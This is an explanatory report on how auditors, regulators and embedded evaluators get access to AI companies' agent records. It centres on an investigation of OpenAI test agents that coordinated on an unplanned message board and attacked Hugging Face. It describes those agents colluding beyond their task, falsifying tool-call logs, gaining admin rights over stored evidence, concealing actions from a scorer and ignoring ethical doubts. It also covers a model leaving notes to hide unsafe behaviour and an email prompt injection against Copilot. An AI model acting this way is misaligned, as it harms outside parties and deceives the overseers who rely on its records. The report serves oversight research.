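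Such a log deters misuse but doesn't prevent it. It also shows the firm what the auditor is interested in. This may be acceptable in a routine audit, but an investigator who suspects the firm of hiding something wouldn't want its administrators to see her searches. She would need someone else to hold the log.

The firm could avoid most of the excess access by having an employee run the search and export only the invoice agent's tool calls. The auditor would then need no role, but she would depend on the firm to hand over everything. She could reduce that dependence by specifying the search, watching the employee run it and recording the number of results. She could then compare the exported payments with the bank's statements, which the firm's administrators can't edit. For an ordinary audit, a supervised export is probably better than a role. Direct access is justified when the auditor has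 a reason to distrust the firm.

These arrangements all depend on decisions the firm made before the audit. If the invoice agent is custom and its developer connected it to Agent 365 only in August, Purview has no record of its tool calls in July, and nobody can recover them, whatever their role. *Control 3.14* therefore tells regulated firms to connect every custom agent before it goes into use. It also recommends that they extend Purview's retention period and keep agents' sign-in logs for at least six years in storage that nobody can overwrite.

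### What a regulator can see

The customer decides who gets these roles. Agent 365 keeps each tenant's data separate, and Microsoft doesn't give other companies access to it in the normal running of the service. Most customers would want this, since the data may include trade secrets and employees' conversations. It also means a regulator sees nothing unless the customer gives it an account or hands over records, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

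Microsoft documents one route for outsiders, designed for partner companies that manage a customer's systems. Once the customer authorises the partner, the partner can give its staff the Admin Agent role (the "agent" is a person), which has almost the same powers as a Global Administrator. That is far too much power for a regulator or an auditor. A firm that wanted to admit one would do better to create an ordinary account with a read-only role and an expiry date.

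The separation between tenants also hides patterns that span companies, such as the bias in hiring agents that Chan and colleagues warn about. If 200 employers use the same recruitment agent, each may have too few applicants to tell bias from chance. An equality body could combine the results, but it would somehow have to find out which firms use the agent, then obtain the results from all 200.

As the platform operator, Microsoft stores every tenant's data, and its figure of 50 million agents shows that it can compile at least some totals across tenants. It could perhaps tell a regulator how many customers use a particular agent without revealing their names or conversations, though whether it may do so would depend on its contracts and the regulator's powers. The roles it offers customers don't provide this view across tenants.

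Independent auditors certify the services that Agent 365 runs on for security and data protection, although Microsoft had not yet placed Agent 365 among the core services to which its commitments in these areas formally apply. The certificates concern how Microsoft handles data, so an auditor can't use them to judge whether a customer's agent paid the right invoices. At Ignite, Microsoft also announced wider cooperation with NIST and said that 40 organisations were taking part in defining open standards for AI systems that outsiders can verify. Common standards could make firms' records comparable, but each firm would still have to agree, or be legally obliged, to share them.

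## Investigating an incident: outside access after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 began leaving messages for one another in a software store that OpenAI ran for its agents. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

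The message board was a shared agent platform that nobody had planned. OpenAI ran the store, deployed the agents and held most of the records, so outsiders could learn little without its cooperation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

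### What the investigators could see

The researchers describe their terms of access in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took part under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

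On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

| Permission | What the investigators had | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Read | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought; 1.2 million entries from the message board | One transcript from before OpenAI cleared an earlier board on 6 July; none from the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
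| Query | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search these records | No direct search of OpenAI's systems; they had to ask for each dataset |
| Test | Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved | No access to the unreleased research model behind the other 95% or so |
| Interview | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth | OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

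### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI at first planned a single two-day visit. It provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and handed over the full copy of the message board late on the last day. It had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell how much relevant activity the search had missed. On 3 August they asked for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken much more time, and it invited them back to clear up their questions.

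On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues measured the gap in their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI matched six, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

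OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the board's address, and invited the investigators back a third time. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a probable author. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity but, because some had pieces missing, contained a little over 90% of it.

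This check works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. But OpenAI supplied both records, whereas the bank statements in the invoice audit came from a third party. The check could reveal that the transcripts were poorly selected, but not that someone had altered both records to match.

The agents could also tamper with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, which showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The cases the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also could not rule out changes to the board, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators learned of the falsified tool calls only on their third visit.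 If OpenAI had ended their access after the planned two days, an outside report would have treated these transcripts as accurate.

Separation of duties therefore has to cover agents as well as staff, so the software that records an agent's actions must run somewhere the agent cannot access. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure.

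### What OpenAI could remove from the report

A redaction right allows an organisation to have specified kinds of information removed from an observer's report. OpenAI had a broader right to remove anything that was not already public. The only exception, agreed at the start, was that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work.

OpenAI used the right mainly to protect trade secrets. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and an explanation of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. It sent comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made changes in response.

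Their one safeguard was a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not mention. According to the published statement, it had not. If the two sides had disagreed, readers would at least have known that something important was missing.

The statement doesn't let readers check the remaining text. For example, the investigators first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board. They thought this was too high and lowered it to 3–4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons. The lower figure may well be right, but readers can't check it.

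### What they concluded

The investigators' account of the motive differs from the early reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written in July, described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents predicted in their chains of thought that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in any other way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

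The transcripts also show that the agents often identified the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in anyway. In their reasoning, they mentioned helping other agents as well as completing their own exercises. In three to six cases, an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. Most attempts at concealment were aimed at the automated scorer, with a few exceptions, such as malicious code submitted to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

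The answer to OpenAI's own question was that ExploitGym had contributed, since its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the way the exercise demands. OpenAI also reports that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

The finding about motive depended on access to the agents' chains of thought. A log of actions alone would have shown agents downloading private datasets, which is equally consistent with stealing answers. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The numbers of messages and participants are therefore more certain than the explanation of why the agents took part. Agents did keep going after they had the answers, however, which supports that explanation.

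### Delegating the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At an ordinary reading speed, one transcript of five million tokens would take a person about 250 hours. Three people with six days on site could not read 1,300 of them, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The investigators described a behaviour, such as deceiving humans. Sol went through every transcript, picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
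2. Other agents running on Sol read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, looked up the context, and wrote reports on what they found.
3. The investigators read the reports and checked some of the passages themselves.

The investigators ran 12 such searches over the full set of transcripts. Delegating the work made the transcripts searchable, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. For several searches, including the final one on how agents evaded security monitoring, the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis.

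Wijk and colleagues are open about the mistakes they caught:

- An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The later search designed to find them still missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.
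- One summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

The misleading summary is the most worrying of these for an investigator, because the error favoured the agent under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from the AIs it used. That assumption is reasonable for a first investigation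 but a poor basis for permanent oversight.

Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's own assessment that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This weakens some of the report's findings more than others. Some results were checked against outside data. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysis agents estimated them from clues in the text. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Results that rest on Sol's judgement are less stable. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was 20% or more under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. Individual stories that Sol chose and summarised are even less reliable, unless a person read the original passage.

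As a precaution, the investigators could repeat the important searches with another company's model, which might not share Sol's biases. OpenAI would probably not want to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an openly available model on its own machines. They could also hide known examples among the transcripts and count how many each model found.

To read on this scale, the investigators also needed a model that could work with the transcripts and enough computing capacity to run it. Sol's safety filters at first interfered with the work because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI had to give the investigators a version without the filters. It also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. A regulator with access to the same records but without the computing capacity to process them would have learned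 far less in six days.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI calls the July investigation independent. Mother Jones, writing about OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what is investigated. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the objection is valid regardless of the lawsuit. It also applies to the July investigation, because the questions needed OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI selected the records and could edit the result.

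Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They consider the access an excellent precedent because OpenAI answered their questions and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on.

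OpenAI's control over the records hindered the investigation less than one might expect, because the investigators could measure what they were missing and OpenAI supplied most of it. OpenAI could have refused, but the investigators would then have stated in their public report that they had seen about 30% of the activity. The right to publish the terms and limits of an investigation gives an observer some leverage even without legal powers.

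Limiting the questions did more harm. According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board, but the people who led the response to a security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. An outside view of why the warning did not reach them would have been especially valuable, but the agreement excluded that question. It also excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned repairs.

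This investigation did not check OpenAI's explanation of the cause either. The company reports that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model. It suspects that the communication resulted from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Both claims are plausible, but the investigators could not examine the training and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

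The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but very little about how well OpenAI supervised them. A company should not get credit for submitting its own conduct to review when it has only invited outsiders to study its agents.

### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically record incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May report.

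The Decoder lists METR's questions separately from the access METR requests, but most of the questions depend on a particular kind of access.

| Question | Access needed to answer it | What the July investigation had |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards? | Transcripts; interviews with staff | Models and instructions; the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope |
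| How did the agents' reasoning change? Did they deceive people or collude? | Complete transcripts, including chains of thought | Most of the relevant transcripts |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | All the models involved, and environments in which to reproduce the incident | No access to the main model; out of scope |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data; interviews; ideally, retraining experiments | None; out of scope |
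| Would the planned repairs remove the cause? | Evidence about the cause, and tests of the repaired model | None; out of scope |

Transcripts record only what happened, so an investigator can't tell from them what an agent would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. To find out how much that message influenced the first agent, an investigator would have to restart it from the same point many times, with and without the message, and compare what it did. This requires the same model and a copy of the environment where the agent's actions can't harm a real company.

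To investigate the training, METR proposes giving a model a written description of the misconduct and having it search the training records for similar cases. If agents had gained high scores by breaking out of their test environments, the search would show how often and in which training runs. It would not prove that those cases caused the July attack. For stronger evidence, investigators would use ablation, which means removing those cases, retraining the model under investigation and seeing whether the behaviour became rarer. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, and the result might not hold for the original model's full training.

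METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The July investigation was of this narrower kind. Its first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's plan, but it did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour. A two-stage approach makes sense, since the public should not wait months to learn which models attacked whom. But the company needs to commit to the second stage at the outset, because it will have less reason to grant deeper access once the first report is out and attention has moved on.

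### Records a company should keep before an incident

METR's plan mainly concerns the access investigators should get after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a year earlier, also covers the records companies should keep beforehand. It groups the causes of incidents into flaws in the system (such as faulty training data), circumstances (such as a malicious email), and errors in how the agent handled its task. It then lists the records that would help tell these causes apart.

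| Kind of record | What goes into the incident report | What the company keeps for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Full inputs and outputs of every component, chains of thought, times and identifiers |
| The system | The exact version of the model and system; links to public documents | Training methods and data descriptions, test results, a log of changes; secure access to the model for serious cases |
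| Tools | What each tool was, what it let the agent do and what access it required | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The paper uses a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show why the fuller records matter. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Outsiders could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The chain of thought could help distinguish these two faults, which may need different fixes.

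Both plans call for complete transcripts and, in serious cases, access to the original model in its original environment. METR goes further on causes because it wants to search the training data itself, while *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for documents describing the data and methods. METR also asks for staff interviews, which are not in the paper's list of records, but the paper covers tools more thoroughly.

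The Hugging Face case supports the paper's emphasis on tools, since the message board was inside one. When OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, it erased the earlier board before the security team understood what the board meant. A copy of the store's contents from before the repair would have let investigators compare the two boards. Staff can't be expected to recognise important evidence during an outage, so companies should make such copies automatically.

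How long a company keeps its logs matters just as much. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a standard period, extending it when an investigation begins, and setting a longer period from the start for agents with risky tools, such as access to a user's accounts. It cites Anthropic, which stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a breach of its rules. OpenAI dates the first message on an agents' board to 12 May but did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, 69 days later. Under a 30-day limit, the earliest evidence would have been deleted by then.

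The paper's list needs two additions for shared platforms. It has no separate entry for messages between agents, so the July investigators had to work out from the transcripts which agents had written and read each message. A platform operator could record this directly. The list also omits ways to detect whether an agent has altered its own log, which were necessary because of the falsified tool calls.

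Even with a complete list, investigators would still have to get the records from whoever holds them. OpenAI could supply 1,196 transcripts with one search because it owned all the agents. If the agents had belonged to 1,200 owners, as they might on Moltbook, the investigators would have had to approach each owner separately, and some owners would have kept no transcript.

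## Evaluators inside the companies: Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack started after the damage was done and had to ask OpenAI for every dataset. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, ideally before anything goes wrong. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but on very different terms.

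### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had tried something similar earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission.

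Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

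The rules on approval were more favourable to METR than in its earlier work, when some companies could review and approve its evaluation reports:

- METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
- METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.
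- Until a company had approved the release of any information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.

The last rule makes the results hard to generalise. A company that expected to look bad could have left, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator would therefore learn little from the report about which of the four supervised its agents worst.

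According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. The results were published in March. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

The right to dispute a redaction has a precedent from the same period. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Ordinary readers can't do this because they can't see the redacted text.

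### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

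Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, set out the case for this access in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the company was about to release. Apollo gives three reasons why that is too little:

- A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor.
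- The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and what staff do when one raises an alarm.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. That seems right, since an unreleased research model ran most of the agents involved. But embedded evaluators with the same access as OpenAI's employees might not have prevented the attack either. Those employees noticed agents using a message board weeks beforehand and didn't prevent it. An outsider's advantage is that she has no product to release and can report what she sees to someone other than her manager.

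"Employee-like" is also vague, because employees of the same company have very different levels of access. An accountant at OpenAI presumably can't read the code that trains its models. Mother Jones quotes a more useful standard that METR proposed in October, which is access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

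Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific claims. The developer makes a claim about safety, evaluators try to verify or disprove it, and the public gets a report. For example, if a company claimed that its monitors would notice an agent trying to disable its own logs, evaluators could test this by having an agent try. Focusing on specific claims keeps an assessment manageable, but someone has to choose them, and a company would prefer claims it expects to be verified.

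### Who decides what evaluators can publish

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

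The worry is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Requiring evaluators to work on the company's computers in its offices reduces this danger. But the measures under discussion have drawbacks. An employee who knows that a colleague is watching the interview will probably say less, and a ban on working at two companies would make it harder for evaluators to compare the companies.

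Redaction is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its agents more capable but their written reasoning less informative. Competitors would like to know the method, but an evaluator would need to at least outline it to explain why monitoring had become less reliable.

Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions. It had told evaluators already known to it that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Even if these replies are accurate, the companies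 could still have considerable control over what evaluators publish. A contract that Reuters saw allowed an AI company to stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access, CNA reports.

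METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three assessments. The first examines a company's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour. The second covers whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third measures how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR says it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models.

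The White House accord that AI executives signed in late September called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so the terms were still set by private contracts. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies have leverage over what evaluators report because they control access. METR had acknowledged that this was true of its own pilot.

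### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October. The table follows CNA's account.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

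Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Those teams are a better benchmark than "employee-like" because they do comparable work. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

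Suppose METR finds that a group of Anthropic's agents runs without monitoring, and Anthropic redacts the number of agents. METR could say that the number matters to its conclusion and that it sees no good reason for the redaction. Readers still wouldn't know the number, but they could ask Anthropic to defend its decision. This is a clear improvement on the July investigation, when investigators could say only in general terms whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

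Three kinds of information remain closed to METR:

- **Customer data.** METR can study the agents that Anthropic uses internally, but it can't read what Anthropic's agents do for a bank or a hospital. For anyone concerned with a shared agent platform, this is the most important restriction, because much of the conduct that affects the public happens in customers' work.
- **Legally privileged material.** This protects confidential legal advice, which any company needs. But companies often involve lawyers after a serious incident, so some of the frankest internal accounts of what went wrong may end up out of reach.
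- **Model architecture.** This is the design of the model, which competitors would value highly. It can matter for safety too, since a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make its chain of thought less useful as evidence.

SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, has much weaker terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes and will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. Starting cautiously makes some sense in a field where a careless report could help someone build a weapon. However, SecureBio has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during a review that will help determine whether it gets better terms. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the conditions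 for better terms in advance.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on testing its models, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face. It describes its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with narrower rights of access and publication. Most of its outside evaluators therefore don't have the access that Amodei's pledge suggested.

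METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). METR describes both as external reviews, so they may not show what its six embedded employees can find or publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), with the assessors' own announcements.

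| Assessor | Question | Extent | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | One training run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
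| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of alignment? | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internals show during training? | A continuing collaboration | OpenAI's internal models and systems |

**Apollo Research** will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not lead them to do this, that they have not tried to do it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. One reason for concern is OpenAI's finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

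Apollo could check whether training encouraged such notes by comparing checkpoints from before and after the notes appeared, and by looking at which attempts training had rewarded. Its access includes relevant code, datasets, reasoning traces and rewards, but only for the models and periods it and OpenAI agree on. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a security objection is genuine, so Apollo will need to report what OpenAI refused and the reason it gave.

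Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

**METR** can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and what OpenAI has agreed to provide. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, so transcripts from the run may show when a bad habit appeared and whether training reinforced it. The July investigators could not examine training at all. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment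 of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

The narrow scope is a serious weakness, because METR had wanted to examine internal incidents. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A broad review of OpenAI's incidents could help to test that allegation, but none of the four agreements provides for one.

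**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will work on site, read raw chains of thought, and run some of their own tests. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for Transluce's work.

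OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, which is useful because someone outside management can then compare them with the published version.

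Transluce's public report can't include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will study at least one such model, but if it deceives people in ways the released models do not, the public won't learn of it from Transluce. This restriction is in tension with the main argument for embedded evaluation, that danger may arise before release. The pilot runs into January 2027, and the two organisations plan to follow it with an assessment of about eight weeks that would include broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

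**Goodfire** studies the internal activity of models, and its researchers will use its software to monitor training and find faults. They will share their results mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. Such work can make a model safer, but someone who helps debug a system is badly placed to audit it afterwards.

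Contact with staff also varies. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. These are presumably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI, in describing their work, promises them access to researchers who can provide context.

### What employees tell Apollo

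OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with, although Apollo may suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor for internal agents was off for a whole weekend. Apollo would then have these options:

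1. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the engineer's account is correct.
2. It can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's records, provided that those records fall within its agreed access.
3. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no other evidence, it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation, and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can't publish the engineer's account.

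The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be mistaken, especially about another team's work, and an offhand remark shouldn't appear in a public report as an established fact. Where records exist, the rule may improve the report by making Apollo look for better evidence.

It works badly for facts that people know but nobody has written down. If a manager told the security team to ignore a warning, there may be no document to find. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI also learns what Apollo has heard and, with a short list of approved employees, could often guess who said it. An employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially would do better to contact a regulator.

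METR's proposal for private interviews would solve part of this problem. Evaluators could also ask every approved employee the same questions, including whether any monitor had been off, so that a request for an attestation wouldn't point to one person. OpenAI could still refuse the attestation, but it would learn less about who had spoken.

### How the two schemes compare

The table sets METR's terms at Anthropic beside the two OpenAI agreements with the fullest published terms.

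| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo or Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed materials for an agreed question |
| Closed to evaluators | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Internal Slack messages; what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons (Apollo); requests OpenAI declines (Transluce) |
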